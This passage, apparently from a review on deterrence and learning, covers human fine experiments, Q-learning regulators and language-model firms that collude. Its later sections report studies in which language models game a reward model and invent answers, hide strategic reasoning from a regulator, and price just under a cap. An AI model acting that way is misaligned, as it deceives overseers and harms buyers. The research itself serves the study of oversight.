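Frequent small fines reduced violations more than rare large ones in all four studies. The difference was largest among participants who had cheated most when nobody was checking, the people an enforcer most needs to deter. It persisted when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance but not the inspection rate, which should have favoured the large fine. It was also larger when inspections were rarer, and disappeared at moderate inspection rates. According to Technion Canada, raising the inspection rate by a few percentage points is enough to reduce violations drastically if the current rate is below 10 per cent. In the table above, violations also fall steeply as the inspection rate rises to 0.1, then level off.

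The researchers attribute the result to small samples, arguing that people soon forget a rare fine. But some of the difference would appear even if memory were perfect. A participant who commits 50 violations at a detection probability of 0.02 has a 36 per cent chance of never being fined, and may reasonably conclude that the researchers rarely check. Roth and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for the role of memory, because its participants knew the odds.

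The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If agents don't know p, the enforcer can publish it, and large fines may recover much of their force. If agents know p but rely on a few remembered experiences, publishing it will do little, and the enforcer has to make unpleasant experiences more common. Perry, Erev and Haruvy (2002), in *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement*, proposed a cheap way to do this. The enforcer tells offenders at once that it has detected the violation, and a later lottery decides whether they pay. Every detection is then unpleasant, but the enforcer has to collect only some of the fines. The scheme reduces the cost of punishment but not of detection, so it suits enforcers for whom monitoring is cheap and prosecution is expensive.

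### The hot-stove effect

A rare fine can also deter an agent for far longer than it should. Suppose an agent's second violation brings a large fine, and the agent stops. Because it no longer violates, it never finds out how seldom the enforcer catches anyone. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They suggested that people and organisations may seem to dislike risk because of how they learn, even if they have no aversion to risk as such.

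In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell attributes this to a difference in which mistakes get corrected. An agent that overrates an option keeps choosing it and soon discovers the truth, but an agent that underrates it stays away, so nothing corrects the mistake. Denrell found that choosing the option less often, without giving it up entirely, is enough for this to happen.

Under the Q-learning update, a single fine can be enough to stop a learner from violating. Suppose a learner has a learning rate of 0.1, and its estimate for violating has climbed to 100 after a long run of undetected violations. Its estimate for complying is 0. If p is 0.02 and the fine is 2,000, violating earns 60 on average, so the fine shouldn't deter anyone. But the first fine brings a reward of −1,900 and lowers the estimate for violating to 100 + 0.1 × (−2,000) = −100. A learner that always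 picks the option with the higher estimate will then comply for ever, because it would need seven undetected violations to make the estimate positive again and it no longer violates.

The same mechanism can encourage violations when the enforcer fines compliant agents by mistake. A wrongful fine of 6,000 would lower this learner's estimate for complying from 0 to −600. The learner might then switch to violating and rarely comply again, so it would have little chance to learn that compliance usually costs nothing.

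### Learning rate and exploration

When fines are rare, the small-sample effect makes learners violate too often, while the hot-stove effect makes them comply too often. Which effect is stronger in a Q-learner depends on how fast it learns and how often it explores.

In the earlier example, the detection probability is 0.02 and the fine is 6,000, so a violation is worth −20 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, a fine lowers the learner's estimate of a violation's value from 100 to −500. Each undetected violation then closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and 100, so the estimate becomes positive after 18 undetected violations. Those 18 violations take about 360 decisions if the learner tries the option with the lower estimate in 5 per cent of decisions, and about 1,800 if it does so in 1 per cent. Once the estimate is positive, the learner violates nearly all the time until the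 next fine, which comes after an average of 50 violations.

With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls much further, to −2,900, but recovers after only five undetected violations because the learner gives heavy weight to recent outcomes. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single fine lowers an estimate of 100 only to 40, so the learner keeps violating until it has been fined several times, but its estimate stays closer to the true average of −20.

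The table shows the approximate long-run share of decisions in which each learner violates. In the second column, the learner finds out after every decision what payoff a violation would have brought, so it doesn't need to explore.

| Learning rate | Sees the outcome of violating every time | Explores in 5% of decisions | Explores in 1% of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 35% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 14% | 3% |
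| 0.01 | 41% | 8% | 2% |

The second column shows the small-sample effect alone. A high learning rate works like a short memory, and the fastest learner violates 90 per cent of the time even though violating loses money. The other two columns also include the hot-stove effect. A learner that sees the payoff from violating only when it violates is slow to correct a bad estimate, and even slower when it seldom explores.

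Roth and colleagues showed their participants what the other option would have paid in each round. This removed the hot-stove effect from their experiment, which helps explain why so many people took the risk. Agents outside the laboratory sometimes have similar information. For example, a driver who keeps to the limit can see other cars speed past unpunished. But a firm that files an honest tax return usually doesn't know what would have happened if it had filed a dishonest one.

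Frequent fines still deter these learners more than rare ones. At a detection probability of 0.2 and a fine of 600, the learner with a learning rate of 0.1 violates 39 per cent of the time if it sees every outcome and 8 per cent if it explores in 5 per cent of decisions. The advantage of frequent fines is 29 percentage points in the first case and about 6 in the second. These are long-run figures, however, and a learner that stops learning before its first fine will keep violating because no fine has discouraged it.

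*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves a related result for epsilon-greedy learners, which explore at random in a small share ε of decisions. The proof assumes that ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring. If one option has a guaranteed payoff and the risky options are no better on average, the learner eventually chooses the guaranteed payoff almost always. When low payoffs reduce its estimate of a risky option, the learner seldom tries that option again, so the estimate changes slowly and the learner avoids the option most of the time.

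Complying is usually the option with a certain outcome, so this kind of learner should lean towards it when the expected fine equals the gain from breaking the rule. But the proof also assumes that risky outcomes are symmetric around their average, and rare fines are highly asymmetric because they combine many small gains with an occasional large loss. In simulations without the symmetry assumption, the learners still avoided risk, but not completely.

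### What drivers learn from a ticket

Speeding tickets can be used to study how people learn from a single fine. A driver who already knew the odds of being caught would treat a ticket as bad luck and drive as before, as long as the penalty for the next offence stayed the same, so a driver who slows down has probably learned something about enforcement.

Dušek and Traxler (2019), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied automatic speed cameras in Říčany, a commuter town near Prague. The cameras recorded the speed of every passing car, and the researchers could follow more than 1.2 million cars for several years. The system ticketed only cars travelling at least 14 km/h above the limit, a threshold that drivers didn't know. Cars just below and just above it were otherwise alike, so the researchers could measure the effect of a ticket by comparing their later speeds, a method called regression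 discontinuity design.

After a ticket, the share of a car's journeys above the speed limit fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and its chance of another ticket fell by 70 per cent. The change was immediate and lasted for at least two years. Cars also slowed down at the town's other cameras, and they didn't speed up between cameras to compensate.

Most of the drivers who slowed down ended up slightly below the speed limit, although they could have avoided a fine by staying less than 14 km/h above it. Dušek and Traxler concluded that a ticket makes drivers expect a penalty for almost any speeding, and that they then experiment too little to discover what the police tolerate. This closely resembles the hot-stove effect. The finding also gives an enforcer a reason to keep a tolerance threshold secret, because agents that know the threshold can bunch just below it.

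### The size of the fine

In Říčany, the fine rose from about $40 to $85 for cars caught at higher speeds, but the larger fine had little additional effect on later speeding. Other studies have found that larger fines do deter more. Goncalves and Mello (2022), in *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?*, compared motorists stopped by lenient and harsh police officers, and estimated that an extra $100 in fines reduced the chance of a new speeding offence in the following year by about 7 per cent. They also found that harsh fines had the least deterrent effect on the motorists most likely to receive them.

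These results may conflict less than they seem. At the American rate, an extra $45 would reduce reoffending by about 3 per cent, which would be hard to detect next to the 70 per cent drop in further tickets that came from receiving any ticket at all.

Speeding fines in Finland differ by much more. Drivers pay a fixed fine of up to €200 for exceeding the limit by 20 km/h or less, and a fine based on their income above that. The income-based fine has no upper limit, and in 2019 an ice hockey player received a ticket for about €120,000. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no drivers who stayed just below the threshold to avoid the larger fine, even among people with high incomes.

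Drivers just above the threshold paid about €200 more on average than those just below it, and this made them 15 per cent less likely to reoffend in the next six months. At the threshold, the fine rose by about €50 for the quarter of drivers with the lowest incomes, whose reoffending didn't change, and by about €500 for the quarter with the highest incomes, whose reoffending fell by 4.5 percentage points. The groups responded similarly to small rises in the fixed fines, so the difference probably comes from the size of the fine and not from the kind of driver.

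Kaila argues that drivers find the real schedule too complicated and assume that fines rise steadily with speed. They ignore the jump before they are fined, and when a ticket is larger than they expected, they conclude that fines rise more steeply than they thought. In Germany, where the schedule is stable and the same for everyone, researchers found that drivers did bunch below the speeds at which fines jump. A stated fine therefore seems to deter people in advance only when they understand it.

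In the two camera studies, the effect of a ticket in Říčany persisted for two years, whereas the effect of a larger ticket in Finland was no longer statistically significant after 12 months. Drivers may forget the amount of a fine sooner than they forget being fined. Drivers in Říčany also passed the same cameras regularly, which may have reminded them of the ticket. The hot-stove effect fits the Říčany result better, while the small-sample model fits the Finnish result better because in that model the ticket becomes one memory among many.

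### Delay

Beccaria thought that punishment should follow a crime quickly, so that people would associate the two more strongly. *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence* (Dušek and Traxler, 2015), an early analysis of the Říčany cameras, seemed to support this view. It found that tickets reduced speeding two to three times as much if they arrived within a month of the offence.

A better test did not reproduce the result. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) studied a backlog that had delayed thousands of tickets by up to three months, then had the authority's software process another 11,250 tickets in random order. Some of these went out within four days and others after two to four weeks. Tickets reduced speeding in every group, and the study found no reliable difference between prompt and late ones. Economists and criminologists surveyed by the researchers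 had expected prompt tickets to work better.

When a ticket went out four or more weeks late, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7 to 9 per cent. Dušek and Traxler think a slow ticket makes drivers doubt that the authority will pursue an unpaid fine. Prompt tickets also get drivers to slow down sooner.

A speeding ticket states the time and place of the offence, so drivers know what they are paying for however late it arrives. A basic Q-learner isn't told which action a fine is for. If the fine arrives after the learner has taken other actions, the update lowers the estimate for the most recent one. The Czech finding therefore applies to agents that can connect a late fine with the act that caused it.

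### After an audit

In laboratory tax games, people often violate more after a fine, whereas both kinds of learning described so far imply that they should violate less. In each round, participants receive an income, decide how much of it to declare, and may be audited at random. Those who have just been audited tend to declare less in the next few rounds. The economist Luigi Mittone called this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed a second shell wouldn't land in the same place.

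One explanation is that participants misunderstand chance and think an audit is less likely soon after the last one. Another is that they want to win back the money they lost. Neither explanation applies to a Q-learner, since a fine can only lower its estimate of the value of evading.

Dušek and Traxler report that randomised audits of real taxpayers usually led to lasting improvements in their compliance, but they cite one study that found the reverse. They also cite a survey in which firms with more experience of audits thought another was more likely. Any of these results is hard to attribute to learning alone, because a large tax bill leaves a taxpayer with less money, which may affect their willingness to take risks.

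Participants in laboratory games often know the audit probability, so they learn nothing new about the risk from being audited. A real taxpayer can learn from an audit how likely the authority is to look and how much it can find. If the audit misses something, the taxpayer may conclude that evasion is safer than it seemed. How much a taxpayer fears another audit also depends on how the authority chooses whom to audit. If it follows up on the people it catches, as in Harrington's scheme, a taxpayer who has been caught is right to be more careful. If it works through a list and won't audit the same person again for years, the taxpayer can correctly conclude that the next tax return is safe.

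## Simulated firms and regulators that learn

An agent that faces a fixed detection probability can eventually learn whether violations are profitable. If the inspector is learning too, that probability changes while the agent is still estimating it. Researchers study this situation by simulating firms and regulators, which also lets them rerun the same market under a different rule.

### What a simulation specifies

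The designer of a simulation first chooses the actions available to each agent, then the rewards. A firm may set its output, price or level of compliance. A regulator may decide only whether to audit, or may also be able to change the rule. Firms usually receive their profit less any fines. A regulator may gain points for each violation it finds, like the inspector in the inspection game, or lose points when consumers suffer harm.

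A regulator that sees each firm's output before deciding whether to audit has a far easier job than one that must decide without that information. The simulation's designer has to limit audits, either with a fixed budget or by charging the regulator for each one, because otherwise the regulator could audit every firm.

The modeler's last choice is which agents learn. If only the firms learn, the regulator is in effect committed to its policy, whereas a regulator that learns can stop auditing once audits are no longer worth their cost. When several agents learn at once, their behavior is not guaranteed to stabilize, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Researchers therefore repeat a simulation many times with different random draws and report the averages.

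### An antitrust authority that learns when to audit

*Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms* (An, Xu and Zhu, 2025) simulates two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. The price is 2 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, both produce 1/3 and earn 0.111 per period. This outcome, called the Cournot equilibrium, is the competitive benchmark. If the firms collude fully, each produces only 0.25, the price rises, and each earns 0.125 per period, about 0.014 more than under competition.

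Both firms were Q-learners and could not communicate, but they still learned to restrict output. Across 1,000 runs, each firm's output settled at an average of 0.274, 18 per cent below the competitive level.

The researchers then added an antitrust authority that was also a Q-learner. It sees both firms' output and decides whether to audit. Each audit costs it 0.05, and it has no fixed audit budget. An audit reveals the firms' costs and therefore how much they would produce if they competed. A firm that produced no more than that amount pays a fine of 0.05, and the authority earns a reward of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the version.

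The table shows the price at the end of learning. The competitive price is 1.333 in both columns. In the second column, each firm's cost is randomly 0.75 or 1.25 each period, and only that firm knows which.

| Authority | Price, fixed costs | Price, random costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.452 | 1.368 |
| Reward equal to the cost of an audit | 1.319 | 1.338 |
| Reward twice the cost | 1.332 | 1.301 |
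| Reward four times the cost | 1.332 | 1.301 |

An and colleagues also derived a static equilibrium, in which the authority and the firms calculate their best strategies instead of learning them. With fixed costs, the authority should audit whenever output is below the threshold and never otherwise, and firms that face a large enough fine should produce exactly the threshold amount. The learners came close to this when the reward exceeded the cost of an audit. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 10/11 of the competitive output, the firms learned to produce about 0.30, the new threshold.

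The authority succeeds in large part because, unlike the inspector in the inspection game, it sees the output figures before deciding whether to audit. It audits only when they look suspicious, so it can maintain the threat without paying to audit compliant firms. The fine is also more than three times the gain from full collusion, so a detection probability of about 0.28 would be enough to deter full collusion.

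Random costs make collusion harder to detect, because low output may come from collusion or from an honest firm with high costs. In the static equilibrium, the authority sometimes audits when both firms produce the low competitive quantity, but not when at least one produces the high quantity. The learning authority only partly matched this. With a reward of twice the audit cost, it didn't audit in either case. With a reward of four times the cost, it also audited when only one firm's output was low.

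In both versions, the price fell below the competitive level because firms with high costs produced more than they would have under competition. The rule as written gives them a reason to, since a firm that produces exactly the competitive amount counts as colluding if the authority audits it. Polluters that cut emissions below the legal limit to avoid mistaken prosecution behave the same way.

The authority whose reward only covered its costs eventually stopped auditing, yet firms with fixed costs still produced slightly more than the competitive amount. An and colleagues suggest that these firms had too little experience of audits to learn the authority's rule. The hot-stove effect is another possible explanation, because the authority audited about half the time at first, and firms that had learned to avoid low output would rarely discover that the audits had stopped.

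The main results held when the authority learned half as fast as the firms, and when it saw only the market price. They also held with actor-critic learning, which is related to policy-gradient training and lets the authority audit with any probability instead of always or never.

A real authority would have a harder task, because the simulated one is told what counts as collusion and learns only when to look for it. Learning is also very slow. The rate at which the programs experiment takes about 139,000 periods to halve, or about 380 years at one decision a day, so a real authority would have to train its program in a simulation and rely on the market resembling that simulation.

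### Firms that search for the boundary

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) examines whether precise rules make it easier for firms to stay just inside the law, which it calls "boundary search". It simulates 80 Q-learning firms, each with a score for how risky its conduct is. The legal limit on that score starts at 0.58. Firms choose among seven strategies, from generous over-compliance to open violation, and also copy profitable competitors. The cheaper strategies generally do more harm.

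A firm's reward is its profit minus compliance costs, the expected penalty and any damage to its reputation. The simulation deducts an expected penalty instead of an occasional large fine, so it leaves out how rare fines affect learners.

The regulator sees only a noisy version of each firm's score. Better measurement alone could make firms look more tightly clustered, so the study separately measured how many firms' actual conduct was within 0.045 of the limit on the legal side. It compared five regimes, with 30 runs of 240 periods each. A "precise" rule is one that software can apply. These are averages over the last 30 per cent of each run:

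| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Harm to consumers | Index of rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, fixed | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise rule, fixed | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise rule, adjusted after harm or clustering | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Precise rule, adjusted by a Q-learning regulator | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 | 3.111 |
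| Precise rule with anti-gaming measures | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 | 0.200 |

Making a fixed rule precise led firms to search more for its boundary, commit more violations and cause more harm. Adjusting the rule in response reduced the harm slightly, but many firms moved close to the new limit.

The anti-gaming regime kept the expected number of audits the same but partly randomised which firms the regulator audited. It also added a check on outcomes that could trigger intervention when a firm's conduct appeared to cause harm, even if its score was within the limit. These changes reduced harm by about an eighth compared with the precise fixed rule, but not below its level under the vague rule.

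In a separate set of 12 runs per design, He removed parts of the anti-gaming regime to see which of them mattered:

| Design | Audit probability | Firms just inside the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full anti-gaming regime | 12% | 38.3% | 0.177 |
| Without random audits | 12% | 38.9% | 0.179 |
| Without the outcome check | 12% | 39.7% | 0.197 |
| More audits only | 16% | 40.8% | 0.196 |

Increasing audits by a third achieved much less than the outcome check. However often the regulator audits a firm against the legal limit, it finds nothing wrong if the firm stays just inside that limit. But the outcome check works only if the regulator can observe harm and trace it to a particular firm, which is often difficult with harms such as air pollution.

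The Q-learning regulator could tighten or relax the limit, increase or reduce audits, or do nothing. It achieved the lowest violation rate but changed the rules about 13 times as much as the ordinary adaptive regulator. Real firms would find it hard to plan around rules that change this much. The study suggests that this regulator may have had too little training and that its reward didn't fully reflect the value of stable rules. Some of the changes may also have been the random experiments that Q-learning requires.

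All the costs, harms and other behavioural parameters in this simulation are invented, not estimated from a real industry. The very small p-values show only that the results don't depend on the random draws. The results still depend on the assumptions, one of which is that a precise rule improves the regulator's measurements and also helps firms adjust faster and copy one another more. When the rule improved only the measurements, 37.6 per cent of firms were just inside the limit, compared with 41.3 per cent under the full set of assumptions. The effect of the anti-gaming measures on clustering also disappeared when clustering was measured within 0.08 of the limit instead of 0.045.

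### Language-model firms under enforced sanctions

Language models can read a rule and the penalty for breaking it, so they may respond within a few rounds, where a Q-learner needs thousands. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with enforced sanctions in a market with two language-model firms. Each firm decided how much of two products to make, without communicating directly with the other. The setting came from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which such firms divided the market, each specialising in the product it could make more cheaply.

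The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes. The first had no governance. In the second, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion with no penalty. The third added a program that checked public output figures for signs of collusion, such as high market concentration, and imposed sanctions. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. It could earn relief by competing again.

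The study uses the usual deterrence condition, with the profit from collusion as the gain. If each firm would earn 1,444 a round by competing and 1,800 by monopolising its cheaper product, as the earlier study's demand and cost figures imply, the gain is 356. A fine of 35 per cent of the 1,800 would be 630, so offsetting the gain would require a detection probability of about 0.56. With a fine of 75 per cent, the required probability would fall to about 0.26.

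To measure collusion, the researchers combined concentration and specialisation into a scale from 0 to 4:

| Regime | Average score | Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

Sanctions reduced the score for all three models tested and all three pairings of different models. The written ban had little effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the ban than without it.

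The threat of sanctions didn't deter most firms. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The firms apparently changed course after being punished. But they also received a notice each round with their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices. In the simulated marketplace described earlier, language models barely responded to a penalty until a note drew their attention to it.

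The measure of collusion is also open to question, because it records which firm makes what but not the price buyers pay. In the earlier study, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which counts as severe specialisation. Under competition, they would make about 47 and 27. Yet with specialisation, total output of each product would be 85 instead of 73 and the price would be 57.5 instead of 63.3, so buyers would be better off. The program also punished firms for the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to judge its success. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game such fixed thresholds.

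### Warnings, damages and vetoes

Studies in which language models set prices measure harm to buyers more directly. Many follow the design of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), in which two models set prices for 300 periods while seeing past results and writing notes to themselves. The models had no instructions to collude, but their prices rose above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars.

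*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 in this setting. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but often left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that set random prices reduced them further. The damages increased with the overcharge, a feature Garra took from a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In Harrington's model, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price a cartel eventually settles on, because charging more doesn't increase the fine. However, the pricing agents in Garra's study faced a steady deduction and didn't have to learn from occasional fines.

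A firm may also sound compliant while still overcharging. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared a regulator that only logged prices with one that could ask for a revision and one that could veto a price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. DeepSeek-Chat V3 went below that price when asked to revise, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every kind of oversight. GPT-5.4 mini set its prices just below the regulator's cap, much as firms bunch below a threshold.

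The researchers compared each model's prices with its private notes, its public justifications and a structured form on which it disclosed its conduct. In what Anto and Vazquez call cosmetic compliance, the public justification left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes. In other cases, even the notes didn't reveal the strategy. The form was the most reliable of the three, but none consistently showed how a model understood the rule, so a regulator has to check the prices themselves.

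Results from one pair of models may not apply to other markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices rose by 22 per cent with two patient language-model firms and 36 per cent with three, but only 3 per cent with five. Collusion broke down when language models competed against Q-learners. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that the same model could price at the competitive level in one deployment and above it in another, depending on details such as its memory and the market data it received.

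### Telling deterrence from habit

High prices alone don't show that firms are colluding. A cartel relies on the threat of retaliation, but firms may also keep prices high out of habit, without noticing what their competitors do. Similarly, a firm that obeys a regulator may be responding to the threat of punishment or acting out of habit.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test to distinguish these cases. They copy a running simulation, including the agents' memories and all future random draws, and force one agent in the copy to cheat for one period. Suppose two firms both charge 1.81, and the researchers make one charge 1.63. If the other firm also drops to 1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, the forced cut must have caused its response.

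The researchers then ask whether the response is a punishment and whether cheating lost money. In this market, a firm that only maximises its current profit will match 29 to 44 per cent of a price cut, so only a larger response can be a punishment. To see whether cheating lost money, they compare the cheater's profit with what it earned in the original run, over the period of the cut and at least the next four periods.

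They applied the test to a pricing game and a trading game. In the trading game, two traders know an asset's value, but the price moves against them as their orders grow. They earn more if both keep their orders small, although each could gain by ordering more. The table shows results for Q-learners and for a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. Each language-model row describes one training run, with the trained model playing against a copy of itself.

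| Agents | Near the cartel outcome? | Response to cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners, pricing | Yes | Cut price by 1.3 times as much | No |
| Q-learners, trading | Yes | None | Yes |
| Language model trained against a rival that copied its last price, pricing | Yes | None | Yes |
| Language model trained against a rival that undercut it, pricing | Yes | Matched the cut | No |

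The Q-learners learned to punish in the pricing game but not in the trading game. In the trading game, they ended up 86 per cent of the way from competition to the cartel outcome, even though a trader that ordered more made a profit and went unpunished. Random price movements had made some large orders lose money, and the learners then avoided large orders (the hot-stove effect). This bias disappears when learners also update their estimates for the orders they didn't place. Learners that cared only about current profit, and so couldn't be deterred by later punishment, ordered even less.

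The two language models in the table charged almost the same price and earned about 50 per cent more than they would have under competition. One had trained against a rival that copied its last price, so it had learned that undercutting brought lower prices in return, but it had never learned to retaliate. When it played against a copy of itself, either firm could have gained by cutting its price by 10 per cent, but neither tried. The other model had trained against a rival that kept undercutting it and had learned to match the cuts, so a 10 per cent cut against its copy lost money.

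This enforcement was weak. Only four of the nine models trained against the undercutting rival enforced high prices with copies of themselves, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. A price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting and earned more, but none of the nine learned to start one. They tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses. When the researchers inserted price wars into the training, the models learned to use them, though mostly in situations like those they had practised in. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed about 30 times as much experience.

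What a model writes is poor evidence of how it will respond to a price cut. Several untrained models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated against a cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The usual statistical check can also mislead. One model instructed to maximise only its current profit still tended to raise and lower its price with its rival's, a pattern that an earlier study had taken as evidence of punishment.

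The test can miss agents that punish only repeated cheating. Researchers also can't copy most real markets, so they would have to build a replica or compare similar markets, which would make the results less precise.

A forced violation can also test a simulated regulator. After learning had finished, An and colleagues made one firm reduce its output by 0.05, and the probability of an audit rose from its minimum to more than 75 per cent. This happened even when the authority's reward only covered its costs, which is hard to reconcile with its final policy of never auditing.

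The experiment shows that the authority reacts, but not that its fines prevent collusion, because a firm that cuts its output below the competitive level alone loses money even without a fine. A better test would reduce both firms' output by 0.05. Each would then gain about 0.012 before fines, but with an audit probability of 75 per cent the expected fine would be 0.0375, making collusion unprofitable. To find out whether the firms comply because of the fines or out of habit, the researchers could remove the authority from a copy of the market and let the firms continue learning. If output stayed at the competitive level for a long time, habit would be the better explanation.

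## Language models trained or warned under audits

A developer can use audits to deter a language model in two ways. One is to check some of the model's answers during training and deduct fines from its rewards, which changes the model's parameters. The other is to state in the prompt how likely it is that someone will check the model's work, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

A model trained under audits learns from the fines, and the habits it forms remain after training ends and the fines stop. A model warned about audits reads the inspection rate p but may never have been fined for the act in question.

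### Fines in the training reward

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that has learned from comparisons between answers to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores are imperfect, and a language model trained to maximise them learns to supply whatever the reward model overvalues. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, treated this as an enforcement problem. In their experiments, a small reward model supplied the proxy reward that the language model earned in training. The average score from two larger reward models, the gold reward, stood for true quality. The difference is what they call rent:

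rent = proxy reward − gold reward.

An answer with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5 has a rent of 1.5. In the version later used to test audits, 41 per cent of the increase in proxy reward over training was rent. About a third of this rent came from formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The proxy also gave higher scores to confident detail, and the model invented answers to 97 per cent of questions about non-existent laws, towns and studies, up from 83 per cent.

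The researchers then audited each answer with probability p. An unaudited answer earned its proxy reward, and an audited one earned

gold reward − F × max(0, rent − τ),

where τ is a tolerance band that about nine in ten answers stayed within before this training. The fine F is a rate per unit of rent above the band. If τ were 0.5 and F were 20, the answer above would earn 2 without an audit and 0.5 − 20 × 1 = −19.5 with one.

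For a model that has already used up the band, another unit of rent earns 1 without an audit and costs F with one. On average it is worth

(1 − p) − pF.

This is the usual deterrence condition with confiscation of the gain. In short trial runs, expected fines of 0.1 and 0.3 closed 17 and 20 per cent, respectively, of the gap in rent between no audits and full use of the gold reward. An expected fine of 1 closed 44 per cent and was the only one of the three large enough to make rent above the band unprofitable.

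Wang and colleagues therefore set pF at 1 and trained three models under each of three policies: p = 0.02 with F = 50, p = 0.05 with F = 20, and p = 0.2 with F = 5. The audits had made the gold reward part of training, so it was no longer a neutral measure of success. The main outcome was instead how often two other language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model's answers to its answers from before this training.

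| Policy | Answers audited | F | Judged win rate | Share of proxy gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

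Across the three policies with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in p (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare, severe audits did only slightly better than no audits. Most of the improvement came between p = 0.02 and p = 0.05, which resembles the levelling-off in experiments with people.

The last column complicates the conclusion that frequent audits deter better. Rare audits with large fines halved the share of the gain that was rent, about as much as the intermediate policy did, but the judges hardly liked the resulting answers any better. Wang and colleagues gave this column less weight because it depends on the gold reward, which the audited models had partly trained on. Still, the fine punishes rent specifically, whereas the win rate measures the quality of the whole answer.

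### Why frequent audits did better

Each of the 600 training steps used 512 answers, so even at p = 0.02 the model's parameters changed in response to about ten audits per step, or some 6,000 in all. Inexperience, which often explains why people underreact to a rare fine, therefore doesn't fit as an explanation here.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to extreme training signals. For an answer with one unit of rent above the band, the fine averages 1 under every policy, but its variance is 49 at an audit rate of p = 0.02 and 4 at p = 0.2. The most negative signal, relative to the policy-gradient baseline, was −28.7 with rare audits, −7.5 with frequent audits and −1.3 with none, so a few fined answers could dominate a training step.

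A large fine on one answer also distorts the training signal for the other answers to the same prompt. The training method compared each answer's score with the average score of the seven others. A fine of 50 on one answer lowers the average that each of the other seven is compared with by about 7, so training makes all seven more likely, whatever their quality. A fine of 5 lowers that average by only 0.7.

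Some other training methods divide each signal by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one answer in eight receives a heavy fine and the others earn similar rewards, the fined answer ends up about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, whether the fine is 5 or 50. This removes the extreme signals, but it also removes most of the effect of a larger fine, much as limited wealth does for a person who can't pay. Rare fines would then probably deter even less, and noisy updates would do less damage.

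A rival explanation is that frequent audits put more gold reward into training. The three policies have equal expected fines, but an audit also takes away the rent, which happens more often when p is higher. The total expected loss from a unit of rent above the band is p(1 + F), which is 1.02 at p = 0.02 and 1.2 at p = 0.2. This makes the frequent policy about 18 per cent harsher on average. It would have needed a fine of 4.1 instead of 5 to match the rare policy.

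At p = 0.05, audits without fines raised the win rate by 0.014 over no audits, while audits with fines raised it by 0.043. Wang and colleagues concluded from this difference that deterrence, not the extra gold reward, caused most of the effect.

That is reasonable at p = 0.05, but they ran the control only there. If the benefit of the gold reward were proportional to p, it would be about 0.006 at p = 0.02 and 0.056 at p = 0.2. The actual gains with fines were 0.006 and 0.048, so the gold reward alone could explain both. The benefit can't stay proportional at much higher values of p, since using the gold reward for every answer gained only 0.091. But without controls at 0.02 and 0.2, we can't tell how much of the increase between them comes from more frequent punishment. The differences are also small, and the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models.

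The same experiments show that a penalty applied every time can do harm if it punishes the wrong thing. Long answers tend to receive unearned reward, so the researchers tried deducting reward for length in every case. Answers shrank from about 424 to 152 tokens (words or parts of words), and the win rate fell to 0.604, well below the result without any penalty.

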